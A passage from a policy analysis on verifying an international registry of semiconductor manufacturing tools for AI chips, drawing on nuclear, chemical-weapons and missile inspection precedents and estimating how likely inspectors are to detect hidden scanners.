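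Their sample list includes EUV scanners, measurement tools, key lenses and lasers, photoresists and machines for advanced packaging. It doesn't include immersion scanners, etching tools or deposition tools, which China relies on to make its AI chips. The list is open-ended, so a treaty could add these tools.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including this one, and their categories included a registry of chip locations but not one of chipmaking tools. Baker's hypothetical 2023 agreement would have each state report the identifiers of the machines that make its AI chips. Neither Baker nor Al Ramiah and colleagues fully list what to record or give a rule for comparing toolmakers' reports with fabs' reports. They also don't discuss how equal rules would work for Chinese toolmakers under American restrictions.

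Those parts of the design below are inferences from two older systems, the IAEA's Additional Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors into ordinary chemical plants.

### Who reports, and what

ASML, Nikon and Canon would report scanners on the allied side, and SMEE, Aishengna and Yuliangsheng would report them in China. A registry of all the main tools would add Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, and on the Chinese side Naura, AMEC, Piotech and SiCarrier. The treaty should define the duty to report by what a company does, because a list of names would soon go out of date (Yuliangsheng has existed only since 2022). The duty should also cover second-hand dealers and chipmakers that build tools for their own use.

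Fabs would report too, so the places where they operate would have to take part. Otherwise the registry could not check ASML's deliveries to TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea against the fabs' own reports. Taiwan's status would complicate this, although the IAEA has inspected nuclear sites there for decades without recognising it as a state.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model for dealing with non-members. For its first three years, members could sell certain chemicals to non-members that certified how they would use them. After that, members could trade those chemicals only with each other, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. A treaty on chipmaking tools could restrict trade in scanners the same way.

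Each record would need at least eight fields.

| Field | What the company reports | Why inspectors need it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Maker, model and serial number | To match the record with a machine |
| Capability | For a scanner, its wavelength, numerical aperture, alignment accuracy and speed | To estimate what the machine could make |
| Dates | When the machine was finished, left the factory and arrived | To tell a late delivery from a missing machine |
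| Buyer | The company that paid and the company that will run the machine | To find purchases through affiliates |
| Location | The fab and the building | To know where to look |
| Upgrades | New parts or software that improve accuracy or speed | To keep the capability field up to date |
| Resale | The new owner and location | To follow the machine after its first sale |
| Scrapping | The date, and the serial numbers of any parts the owner kept | To check that nobody moved or rebuilt the machine |

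The treaty would also have to define which tools count. Model names are a poor test because a toolmaker can rename a machine. For scanners, a better test is the finest pattern the machine can print, calculated by formula. At best, a dry scanner with a 193-nanometre laser and a numerical aperture of 0.93 can print down to about 52 nanometres, an immersion scanner to about 36, and a standard EUV scanner to about 10. Counting every scanner that can print below 45 nanometres would include immersion and EUV machines from any maker and leave out dry ones. Etching and deposition tools have no single number like this and would need a longer technical list.

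### The matching rule

At the end of each year, a toolmaker's figures should balance:

$$\text{opening stock} + \text{production} = \text{deliveries} + \text{scrapping} + \text{closing stock}$$

Any old machines the toolmaker takes back to refurbish go on the left side. Each delivery must also match a fab's receipt for the same serial number.

Suppose a toolmaker starts the year with no etching tools and builds 12, numbered 1 to 12. Fabs report receiving nine, numbers 1 to 8 and number 10. The toolmaker still has numbers 11 and 12 in its warehouse and has scrapped none.

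$$(0 + 12) - (9 + 0 + 2) = 1$$

Nobody has accounted for tool number 9. If the toolmaker reports ten deliveries, the registry's staff would first ask the buyer it names for that tool. If the toolmaker reports only nine, its own figures don't balance, and staff would ask the toolmaker.

They might allow 60 days for an answer, the time the Additional Protocol gives a government to confirm an import. Most answers would probably be mundane, such as that the machine was still with the haulage company or that a fab had mistyped the serial number. If the answer didn't match the documents, inspectors would visit the toolmaker to read its shipping records, then go to where the machine was supposed to be.

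If the toolmaker instead reported only 11 of the 12 machines it built and numbered those 11 without a gap, the records would balance and the twelfth machine would stay hidden. The rule therefore needs an independent check on production, such as monitoring at the factory gate.

### Most chemical trade records don't match

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already report certain chemical exports and imports, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares the exporter's figures with the importer's. In a typical case from the OPCW (2022), one state declares exporting 55 tonnes of a chemical and the other declares importing 20, leaving 35 tonnes unexplained.

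Such mismatches are common. The OPCW (2023) counted discrepancies in 618 of the 831 transfers in 2021 that were large enough to declare, or 74%. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports 581 of 817 for 2019, or 71%, and describes earlier years as similar. One cause was that states had not agreed on what "import" and "export" meant. According to the WTO, they adopted a common interpretation in 2008 to reduce the discrepancies, but the rate was still above 70% more than a decade later.

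If a tool registry produced mismatches at that rate, its staff would struggle to tell a hidden scanner from a clerical error. It should produce fewer, because each scanner has its own serial number, whereas chemical declarations add up a year's trade in tonnes. The treaty would still have to define when a delivery takes place. If a scanner leaves a Shanghai factory on 29 December and reaches the fab on 3 January, the two companies could report it in different years. Recording both dates would solve this.

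The OPCW also ignores differences below a set amount, which a scanner registry couldn't afford to do.

### Equipment declarations under the Additional Protocol

The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) lists 15 kinds of manufacturing and construction that a state must declare. They include assembling centrifuges, making reactor control rods and building hot cells, the shielded rooms where workers handle radioactive material by remote control. The state must also describe the scale of the work at each location.

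The quarterly export reports are more detailed and include the quantity and date of each shipment. In the United States, the companies involved fill in the forms. The *Draft Handbook for Locations* lists one form for exports, one for confirming imports and one for reporting that nothing has changed.

Under the protocol, the IAEA can learn roughly how many centrifuges a factory makes and how many it exports, but the state doesn't have to report which of its own plants received the rest. A registry of chipmaking tools that copied these rules would omit the sales that matter most, such as those from Naura to SMIC.

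The protocol's rules for visits would transfer better to a tool treaty. Under complementary access, inspectors can visit equipment factories and read production and shipping records. But a state that cannot provide access may try to satisfy the IAEA by other means, and the treaty would need a stricter rule.

The IAEA's board can amend the equipment lists on the advice of experts, and changes take effect after four months. A tool registry would need a similar process because chipmaking changes quickly. Even the nuclear lists need review. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, compares them with newer technologies, including systems that would drive a reactor with a particle accelerator.

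### How inspectors check chemical companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model for a dual-use industry. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. It also covers plants that make other organic chemicals, because some of those plants could switch to making weapons. The figures below are for 2022, when the pandemic was still limiting inspections.

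| Category | Sites open to inspection | Yearly amount that triggers inspection | Inspections in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with little or no peaceful use | 28 | Any production at a declared facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2: chemicals with limited commercial use | 209 | 10 kg to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 49 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | 339 | 200 tonnes | 6 |
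| Plants making other organic chemicals | 4,335 | 200 tonnes | 94 |

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visited about a quarter of the Schedule 2 sites but only 2% of the ordinary chemical plants. A tool treaty could likewise concentrate on scanners and check other tools at random.

A company with a Schedule 2 plant declares the plant's capacity, last year's output and next year's plans. It also declares whether it used the chemical on site, exported it or sold it within the country, and to what kind of buyer. These declarations come closer to what a tool registry needs than those under the Additional Protocol, though the company doesn't have to name its domestic customers.

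During the first inspection of a Schedule 2 site, inspectors assess the risk and draft a facility agreement, which sets out how often they will return and what they will do there. They give at least 48 hours' notice of later inspections, which last up to 96 hours. A site receives no more than two inspections a year, at unpredictable times.

Chemical weapons inspectors apply the matching rule to chemicals. According to the UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a British government guide for companies, they use invoices, delivery notes and stock counts to reconstruct up to three years or more of production, purchases, sales and losses, and check whether the totals balance.

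Under managed access, companies may cover equipment, put away papers, log off computers or limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. They can also let inspectors pick one building or filing cabinet at random. The guide warns companies to use these methods sparingly, because routine use arouses suspicion.

Inspectors grade the problems they find. Small errors, such as a wrong address, lead to a request for better information. An undeclared plant is an "issue requiring further attention". The most serious grade, an "uncertainty", means that inspectors couldn't balance the figures or get into the places they needed to see. The 160 inspections in 2022 produced 103 requests for better information, 11 issues and no uncertainties.

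By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025). Private companies can evidently tolerate such visits. These inspections check what states have declared. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of an undeclared site in another member state, but none ever has.

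### A visit to a toolmaker

Inspectors could follow the same routine at ASML's main factory in Veldhoven and at Aishengna's factory in Shanghai. They would count the machines in the assembly halls and the warehouse, read their serial numbers, and compare them with production and shipping records. They could also check parts purchases. An immersion scanner needs one projection lens, so a factory that had bought eight lenses and reported five scanners would have to show inspectors the other three lenses.

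None of this requires inspectors to look inside a machine, and the company could cover the optics and switch off control screens. Checking a scanner's declared capability is harder. The company could print a standard test pattern, and inspectors could measure the lines. ASML might object to sharing these measurements with a body that had Chinese members, and Aishengna might not want anyone to know how well its scanner works.

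The chemical precedent is only partly reassuring, because a chemical company can lock away a recipe, while an expert might learn something just from seeing how a scanner fits together. The choice of inspectors would therefore matter. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can reject any inspector the IAEA proposes. With the same right, the Netherlands could refuse Chinese inspectors and China could refuse Americans, so the treaty body would have to find experts whom both accepted.

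### Scanners only, or every tool?

A registry of only immersion and EUV scanners would be much easier to run than one that also covered etching and deposition tools, and it would still give an upper limit on each fab's output of advanced chips. Etching and deposition tools are far more numerous, and fabs use the same types for memory, phone processors and car chips.

Suppose the world has 1,500 immersion and EUV scanners and 60,000 other important tools, and that 1% of records contain an innocent error each year. A registry of scanners alone would produce 15 queries a year, and a registry of all the tools would produce 615. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic, so a body of similar size would have to settle most of the 615 queries by reviewing documents rather than inspecting sites.

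A full registry would make a secret fab harder to equip, however. Suppose the fab needs one scanner and 40 other tools, and that inspectors have a 5% chance of noticing each missing machine. If only scanners are on the register, the chance of discovery is 5%. If all 41 machines are, it is

$$1 - 0.95^{41} \approx 88\%$$

This overstates the benefit by treating each machine as a separate risk. A government that controlled both its toolmakers and its fabs could remove all 41 from the records together. That would be harder if some of the tools were foreign. Chinese fabs, for example, still buy most of their measurement tools abroad, and KLA would report the ones it had sold.

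Records of other tools can also help inspectors check the scanner count. If a fab declares enough scanners for 50,000 wafers a month but enough etching tools for 80,000, it may have scanners it hasn't declared. It may instead have bought etching tools early for an expansion, so inspectors would have reason to ask about the imbalance but not enough evidence to accuse the fab of hiding scanners.

A sensible compromise would sort tools into schedules with different reporting rules. Companies would report every scanner individually and update the record whenever one moved. For advanced etching, deposition and measurement tools, they would report yearly totals for each fab, and inspectors would check a few fabs at random. The registry would exclude older tools. If states could agree to register only one category at first, it should be scanners.

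### Equal rules, unequal industries

The allied toolmakers would have far more to report, but each Chinese record would add more new information, because ASML already publishes its sales by machine type and region, while Aishengna publishes nothing.

The two sides would also get different levels of assurance from the same number of visits. Suppose inspectors can check 20 records at each toolmaker. At Aishengna, which planned to build five scanners in 2026, they could check every record. ASML deploys about 130 immersion scanners in a typical year. If five of those 130 records were false, checking 20 would give inspectors about a 57% chance of finding at least one. China could reasonably ask for a larger sample at ASML, and ASML would complain that it faced more checks than its rival.

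Western and Chinese tool records both contain commercial secrets. An order for twenty scanners shows that a fab plans to expand, perhaps a year or two before any new chips appear. Intel would not want Samsung to see its orders, and SMIC would want to keep its own from TSMC.

Chinese companies also worry that the registry could expose their customers to US restrictions. Naura is already on the US Entity List, and its records would show which fabs buy its machines. A treaty could forbid using the records this way, but it would be hard to prove that Washington had chosen a target because of the registry.

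Keeping the information from governments would be safer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention partly does this. A member can ask the OPCW for a list of declared Schedule 2 sites, with their owners, their locations and the chemicals they handle. The list leaves out each plant's capacity and the quantities it makes. With a tool registry, governments could similarly see which types of tool a fab has, while only the treaty body's staff could see how many it has and who made them. The allies might find this unsatisfying, because they most want to know the number of Chinese tools. National totals for each type of tool would give them that number without naming any company.

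Exempting fabs that make military chips from a tool treaty would be dangerous, because the United States or China could move a scanner into such a fab and stop reporting it. The UK government (2018) accepted the Additional Protocol with a similar gap, agreeing to declare the manufacture of nuclear equipment only where the work has links with a state that has no nuclear weapons. Britain could accept the protocol on those terms because it was not meant to limit Britain's own weapons.

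Both sides would still gain from a registry. The allies would get a count of Chinese-made tools, which their own suppliers can't provide. That count is of little use while China builds five scanners a year, but would be much more useful if it built fifty. China would benefit sooner because the allies already have a large fleet of tools. The registry would show it how fast American and allied fabs were expanding. China could also use the registry to answer accusations, such as the American suspicion in 2026 that it had obtained an EUV machine.

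### Revealing the records in stages

Governments could join the registry without opening all their records at once. At first, each side would disclose only its totals for each type of tool and give the treaty body a digital fingerprint of every individual record. The fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from the record with a hash function. Changing one digit in the record changes the whole string. If the record includes a long random code, nobody can work out its contents from the fingerprint.

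When inspectors chose a fab to visit, its owner would disclose its records to them. Inspectors would run the records through the same hash function and compare the results with the fingerprints they already had, to check whether anyone had altered a record after hearing about the visit.

The treaty body could also use fingerprints to match toolmakers' sales with fabs' purchases. The toolmaker and the fab would agree on a random code for each machine, and each would make a fingerprint from the code, model and serial number. In the earlier example, nine pairs of fingerprints would match. The toolmaker would have to open only three records, for the two etching tools in its warehouse and the missing one. If the government handed in all its fabs' fingerprints together, the treaty body could confirm the nine sales without learning which fabs had bought the machines.

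Researchers at Princeton University proposed a similar method for nuclear warheads in 2019, and applying it to chipmaking tools is an inference from their work. OPCW members have discussed a related prototype for chemical trade that uses a distributed ledger, a shared database that no single member can change without the others noticing.

Encryption would make clerical errors harder to sort out. If a fab mistypes one digit, the fingerprint of its record looks nothing like the toolmaker's, and staff can't see that the two records are nearly identical. Given how often chemical declarations disagree, both sides should first practise with readable records of older tools that neither considers sensitive.

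Once the matching worked, the two sides could open their scanner records to the treaty body, and inspectors could make their first visits to fabs. The two sides could provide totals for other tools later.

Starting with fingerprints would make joining safer for China, but it would leave the allies with less information if China withdrew. They would have national totals and fingerprints they couldn't read, instead of serial numbers and locations.

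## How could inspectors monitor tools that a state builds for itself?

Inspectors would have to count home-built scanners themselves, starting with the parts that are hardest to make. A registry that compares toolmakers' deliveries with fabs' receipts works only if toolmakers and fabs don't coordinate their reports. In China, the government would submit the declarations for both Aishengna and the fabs that buy from it. If the government wanted to hide a scanner, it could work with Aishengna and the fabs to leave it out, and their records would still match. The US government could try the same with a secret order to an American toolmaker.

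That leaves inspectors with what they can see, measure or seal, and what they learn from people and firms the state doesn't control. Researchers have written little about how to collect either kind of evidence from toolmakers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists five ways to intervene in chip manufacturing. They include restricting access to equipment and inspecting fabs, but not inspecting the factories that make the equipment.

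### A scanner from laser to repair

Several workplaces contribute to an immersion scanner before it prints a chip. One firm builds the laser, another grinds, polishes and coats the lenses and mounts them in a barrel, and a third may build the stage that positions the wafer. The toolmaker assembles these parts, tests the machine and ships it in modules to the fab. Engineers reassemble it there and return for years to repair it.

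No draft treaty says what inspectors should do at each point, so the table below is an inference from how toolmakers work.

| Stage | What inspectors could do | Design information at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Count finished lasers and record serial numbers | Little, since the laser stays in its housing |
| Optics | Count finished lenses and seal each barrel | A lot in the polishing and coating rooms, little if inspectors see only closed barrels |
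| Wafer stage | Count and tag each one | A lot if the position sensors are visible, little if the maker covers them |
| Assembly | Record which tagged parts go into which machine | Some, because the layout is visible |
| Testing | Measure the lines on a test wafer | A lot, because the lines show how well the machine works |
| Shipment | Weigh crates and read tags at the gate | Little |
| Installation | Compare the tags with the gate record and note the location | Little about the scanner, but some about the fab |
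| Service | Check the seals and watch engineers replace tagged parts | Some, because repairs show which parts fail |

The projection lens is the best part for inspectors to track. Each immersion scanner needs one, few firms can make it, and a state can't have more working scanners than lenses. Lasers are less useful because fabs keep spares and some dry scanners use the same type. Stages are also a poor guide to the number of scanners, since some scanners have two.

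Inspectors should begin at the optics firm, because if they watched only final assembly, they would miss a lens sent straight from the firm to a hidden workshop. Likely starting points in China include two institutes that the AI Futures Project names: the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, which Reuters linked to the EUV programme, and the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, where a former ASML scientist leads work on light sources. If the rules applied equally, inspectors would also count lenses at the Zeiss subsidiary in Germany that supplies ASML.

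### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's missile production under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Arms Control Wonk (2009) explains that watching production gives each side some confidence that the other isn't building up missiles designed to be hard to find.

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which a plant at Votkinsk was still assembling. The two missiles had similar first stages and were carried in similar canisters and railcars. Their second stages differed in length, measuring 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

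From July 1988, each side could station up to 30 resident inspectors outside one of the other's plants. The Americans went to Votkinsk and the Soviets to a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. The inspectors could watch the exits day and night and patrol the fence, but could not go inside.

The inspection protocol, also published by FAS, allowed each plant one main gate and no more than two other exits. The host had to declare any shipment through the main gate that was large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile or its longest stage. Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle that left, take images of the contents of missile canisters, and look inside up to eight canisters a year. Vehicles too small or too light to carry a banned missile or its longest stage needed no further inspection. That kept the work manageable at Magna, where 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left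 each week.

The worst dispute was over the inspection equipment. The American X-ray machine at Votkinsk was not ready until January 1990, and Soviet officials then objected to its safety procedures and to how the Americans would store the data. That March, three railcars carrying missiles left without an X-ray scan, although inspectors measured them by hand. The two governments settled the dispute by the end of the month, about twenty months after the first inspectors had arrived. Before a treaty on chipmaking tools takes effect, the parties should therefore agree on which instruments inspectors may use.

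Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, after thirteen years. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) kept American monitors at Votkinsk. START did not allow X-rays, but monitors recorded a unique identifier on each missile, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

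Toolmakers pose a similar problem to Votkinsk, because the same factory could build dry scanners, which a treaty might leave out, and immersion scanners, which it would count. Suppose 40 crated scanners leave a factory in a year. The toolmaker declares them all as dry, but four are immersion machines. If inspectors open eight crates at random, their chance of finding at least one of the four is

$$1-\frac{32\times31\times30\times29}{40\times39\times38\times37}\approx 61\%$$

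Opening 16 would raise it to 88%.

A size limit would work less well for scanners than for missiles. A toolmaker can ship a scanner in modules, so the limit would have to be small enough to catch a single lens barrel, and many ordinary deliveries would exceed it. Tags on the lenses would help inspectors identify the relevant crates. Gate monitoring also covers only the plant where it is set up, so a second, undeclared factory would go uninspected.

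### Counting centrifuge parts in Iran

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran went further back in the production process by covering two centrifuge parts: the rotor tube, which spins, and the bellows, a flexible joint between sections of tube. The annex, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), placed both under surveillance for 20 years. Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows and report any changes. The IAEA could count and number them all, including those already inside centrifuges.

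Iran also had to declare the machines that made these parts, including flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin tubes, and filament-winding machines, which wrap fibre around a form. The IAEA could monitor these machines continuously. For scanners, the equivalent would be the machines that polish and coat lenses. A camera could show when a polishing machine was running without revealing the exact shape of the lens.

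Iran stopped allowing this access in February 2021, but under a temporary arrangement the IAEA's cameras kept running. Inspectors serviced them every three months, and the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. In June 2021 an incident that Iran called Israeli sabotage damaged the workshop at Karaj. When inspectors saw the four cameras from the workshop that September, one was destroyed and another badly damaged. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing, according to an IAEA report seen by Bloomberg (2021).

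Iran let the IAEA install new cameras at Karaj in December, but inspectors could not be sure whether the workshop had made anything in the meantime. The next month, Iran said it would make rotors and bellows at a new site in Esfahan instead, JNS reported. Iran later allowed cameras there.

In June 2022, Iran ordered the removal of all monitoring equipment added under the 2015 agreement, including 27 cameras. The IAEA said in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the cameras were back within three to four weeks, but they were not. In May 2023, the IAEA reported that it had reinstalled cameras at the Esfahan workshops, but in its September 2025 report it confirmed that the gap in its knowledge of centrifuges, rotors and bellows is permanent.

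Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors still visited Iran's enrichment plants, where more than 20,000 centrifuges were installed, but they could not tell how many more Iran had built and stored elsewhere. Israel then attacked several of the centrifuge workshops, which made it even harder to reconstruct what they had produced. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could provide no information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges. If inspectors visited declared fabs but nobody monitored the toolmakers, they likewise could not tell how many more tools a state had built and stored elsewhere.

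Part of the problem was that the recordings stayed in Iran. A tool treaty could require cameras to send encrypted copies abroad every day, so that inspectors would still have the earlier footage if a state cut the connection. Toolmakers would want to limit what the cameras showed, since the recordings would leave the country.

The treaty would also need a quick response to a loss of monitoring. If a factory builds twenty scanners a year, a gap of about six months, like the one at Karaj, could hide up to ten. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting production at untracked fabs. The same rule could apply to a toolmaker that lost its cameras, though a state that had expelled the inspectors might ignore it.

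### Who could replace the vendor's engineers?

Other sources could give inspectors some of what ASML's engineers learn about the company's machines, but some are less independent of the Chinese government than those engineers are.

When a state builds its own tools, the closest substitute for monitoring a foreign toolmaker is monitoring foreign component suppliers. Many of the critical parts in Chinese immersion scanners come from Japan. If each scanner needed a part that only one Japanese firm made, the firm's sales to China, plus any parts China already had in stock, would limit how many scanners China could build. The limit would be less reliable if buyers used intermediary companies, as they reportedly did for the EUV prototype, and it would no longer apply once a Chinese firm could make the part.

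Chinese component suppliers would make concealment harder, even though they answer to the same government as the toolmaker. If a laser maker honestly reported selling 20 lasers and the toolmaker reported building only 19 scanners, inspectors would ask about the remaining laser. To hide a scanner, the government would have to coordinate false records across every supplier whose parts inspectors were counting.

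Photoresist is another fairly independent source of evidence for now, because Chinese firms supply so little of the kind that immersion scanners use. It also usually keeps for only months, which limits stockpiling. If a fab bought 30% more resist than its declared scanners could use, inspectors would have reason to look for another scanner. Laser gas is less helpful because the mixture in an argon fluoride laser is mostly neon, which China produces itself. Chinese firms could therefore supply gas to a hidden scanner without any foreign company noticing.

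Each scanner logs its own use, but the toolmaker writes the software and the fab runs the machine, so either could alter the log. Inspectors could instead attach a sealed sensor that counts the laser's pulses. The INF protocol set a precedent by letting inspectors install their own equipment, including devices to authenticate data, and barring the host from interfering with it. A pulse counter would show roughly how much a scanner was printing, which fabs might consider a trade secret, and inspectors could attach one only to a scanner they had found.

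Employees may know about a scanner that their state builds for itself. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, including for checking claims about chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which five include protections for whistleblowers and four include interviews or other human intelligence.

The number of people involved makes a large difference. Suppose 500 people know about a secret scanner project, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

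$$1-0.999^{500}\approx 39\%$$

Over five years it rises to 92%. For a workshop of 50 people, it is only about 5% a year. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but a government that punished one whistleblower could frighten all the others.

An interview is independent only if the employee can speak without a manager or official in the room and is safe afterwards. A domestic whistleblower law would offer little protection if the government itself were hiding a scanner. The treaty body would need its own channel for reports, and other countries would have to offer asylum to employees and their families. Rival governments could invent reports, so a tip should lead to a visit, not be treated as proof.

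### Machines that never leave a factory

A gate monitor would have missed China's EUV prototype, because the team built it in a laboratory in Shenzhen and had no need to ship it. A chipmaker could likewise assemble a scanner inside its own fab from parts that arrive in separate deliveries, and the finished machine would never leave the building.

The treaty would therefore have to define when a collection of parts becomes a scanner. One option is when someone installs a projection lens above a wafer stage, a definition that would apply whether this happens in a factory, a laboratory or a fab. The owner would have to declare the machine within a few days, even if it had not yet printed a working chip. Laboratories that develop lithography machines would also have to accept visits. Inspectors could record a prototype's lens and location without studying its light source, which its builders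 would probably most want to protect.

Test machines need to be reported too, since a prototype on loan to a fab may print usable chips before anyone has bought it. If the duty to report began only with a sale, this machine would stay off the register.

Inspectors could also miss tools built from salvaged parts. The EUV prototype reportedly contains parts from ASML, Canon and Nikon machines, and about 100 recent graduates were taking components apart and reassembling them. A workshop could build an immersion scanner from the lens of one broken machine and the stage of another. No factory would have made the rebuilt scanner, and the register would list both original machines as scrap.

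Tracking the lenses would also cover this case. Suppose inspectors have tagged 210 lenses in a country. The country's fabs show inspectors 200 of them in working scanners and say the machines that held the other ten have been scrapped. If only six of those ten lenses are in storage, the other four could be in undeclared scanners. Owners should therefore have to keep the lens from a scrapped machine until inspectors have either watched it being destroyed or sealed it in storage. This method works only for lenses that inspectors have already tagged.

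### Twenty scanners and thousands of other tools

Inspectors could track every Chinese immersion scanner individually. Aishengna planned to build about five in 2026, or one every ten weeks, and about twenty in 2027. A resident team of 30, like the one at Votkinsk, would have little to do most days. A few inspectors and cameras at the optics firm and the assembly plant could probably cover that output. ASML builds far more scanners, so its factory would need a larger team.

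Etching and deposition tools are much more numerous than scanners. No public source gives a count, but a rough estimate is possible from the revenue of Naura, one of several large makers. Naura earned about 27 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025. If all of that came from tools averaging 15 million yuan each, it sold about 1,800 in nine months, or 2,400 a year. That is 120 times the number of scanners Aishengna planned for 2027, and it excludes the other makers' tools.

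Inspectors at Naura's gates could count ten tools each working day, since those at Magna handled more vehicles than that. Following each tool to a fab and checking on it for years would take far more people, but the treaty body could instead trace a random sample. If a state diverted 40 of the 2,400 tools to a secret fab and falsely reported that they went to declared ones, inspectors would need to trace about 134 tools a year, or fewer than three a week, to have a 90% chance of catching at least one diverted tool.

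The sample would include only tools that had passed through a monitored gate. If Naura built the 40 tools at an undeclared site, inspectors could trace every machine on their list and still find nothing wrong.

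## How could inspectors tell whether a first declaration is complete?

Inspectors could never be certain that a state's first declaration is complete. But they could make a large omission risky by comparing the declaration with evidence the state didn't prepare for them, such as old production records, foreign toolmakers' sales lists and the chips already in use.

The first declaration needs this extra scrutiny because it covers everything the state bought or built before monitoring began. Once a treaty is in force, inspectors can record each new scanner as it leaves the factory. They can't do this for scanners already in fabs, so if the state leaves one off the first declaration, it may stay off all the later ones.

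### Forty fabs and a forty-first

To check that a declaration is correct, inspectors visit the places on the list and compare what they find with what the state declared. Suppose a state declares 40 fabs, and two of them hold tools that it left off the list. If inspectors choose ten fabs at random and search them thoroughly, the chance that they visit at least one of the two is

$$1-\frac{30\times29}{40\times39}\approx 44\%$$

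The fraction is the chance that both are among the 30 fabs the inspectors skip. Visiting 27 fabs would raise the chance of discovery to 90%, and visiting all 40 would make it certain. But even then, inspectors would not find a fab the state had left off its list, because they choose their visits from that list.

The IAEA learned from Iraq's secret programme that a declaration can be correct but incomplete. Demetrius Perricos, an IAEA inspector, recalled in a conversation published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, that the agency's staff then began to discuss completeness because "correctness is not good enough". The agency's early attempts to test completeness, in South Africa and North Korea, ended very differently.

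### South Africa opened its records

South Africa had been enriching uranium outside safeguards for more than a decade when its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September 1991. It gave the IAEA a list of the nuclear material it held, and inspectors had to work out whether it had made more than it listed.

According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the country's Atomic Energy Corporation first offered inspectors the operating records of its closed pilot enrichment plant. When the inspectors said this wasn't enough, the corporation added the accounts of both its enrichment plants, data on uranium imports and transfers, and the pilot plant's electricity use since 1980. The inspectors checked a random selection of these records and looked closely at periods when production had risen or fallen.

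They also calculated a balance for uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. Enrichment only moves uranium-235 from one batch of uranium to another, so the amount that enters a plant should equal the amount in the enriched product, the depleted leftovers and any losses. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 710 kilograms of uranium-235. If its records show 300 kilograms in the product and 380 in the leftovers, 30 kilograms are unaccounted for. That is more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb, but an 8% error in measuring the uranium-235 in the leftovers would explain it.

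South Africa's real balances had this problem, with discrepancies at both plants. The pilot plant's managers had never measured the depleted uranium carefully because they considered it almost worthless. In September 1992 the IAEA reported the discrepancies but said it had found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

Inspectors returned four more times and examined thousands of records, including technical reports on how the plant's chemistry had reduced its output. They also used the operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), both the balance and this estimate were consistent with the declared amount. The discrepancy at the second plant, which made only low-enriched uranium, was still unresolved after 22 inspection missions to the country.

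In March 1993, eighteen months after the agreement took effect, South Africa's president announced that the country had once built nuclear weapons. It had made six, plus the uranium core of a seventh. It had melted down the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation before the agreement took effect, so the declaration already included it.

The inspectors' 1992 conclusion about the material therefore held up, although they had not known about the weapons. They had visited a site in the Kalahari Desert, where South African officials told them that the air force used a building there for storage and as a workshop. South Africa later acknowledged digging two shafts for nuclear tests at the site. The 1992 list of places visited also does not include the Circle, the complex where the state arms company had built the weapons. A first declaration of chipmaking tools could likewise list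 every scanner but hide what the state had used them for.

The inspectors depended on cooperation and luck. The agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, yet many from the mid-1970s had survived. But South Africa had destroyed most of the weapons programme's classified documents by March 1993, and it withheld the shipping papers for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers.

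### North Korea's samples didn't match

The IAEA Bulletin reports that North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992 and that the country submitted its first report on 4 May. It declared roughly 100 grams of separated plutonium, according to *Presentations by David Albright*.

Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves liquid waste with traces of the same plutonium, so samples of the product and the waste should match. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* explains that North Korea's samples did not match, which suggested that it had more plutonium than it had declared. The samples alone could not show how much more, so inspectors wanted to test the waste at two other sites, which American satellites had photographed. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, said that someone had covered and landscaped one of the sites the previous autumn.

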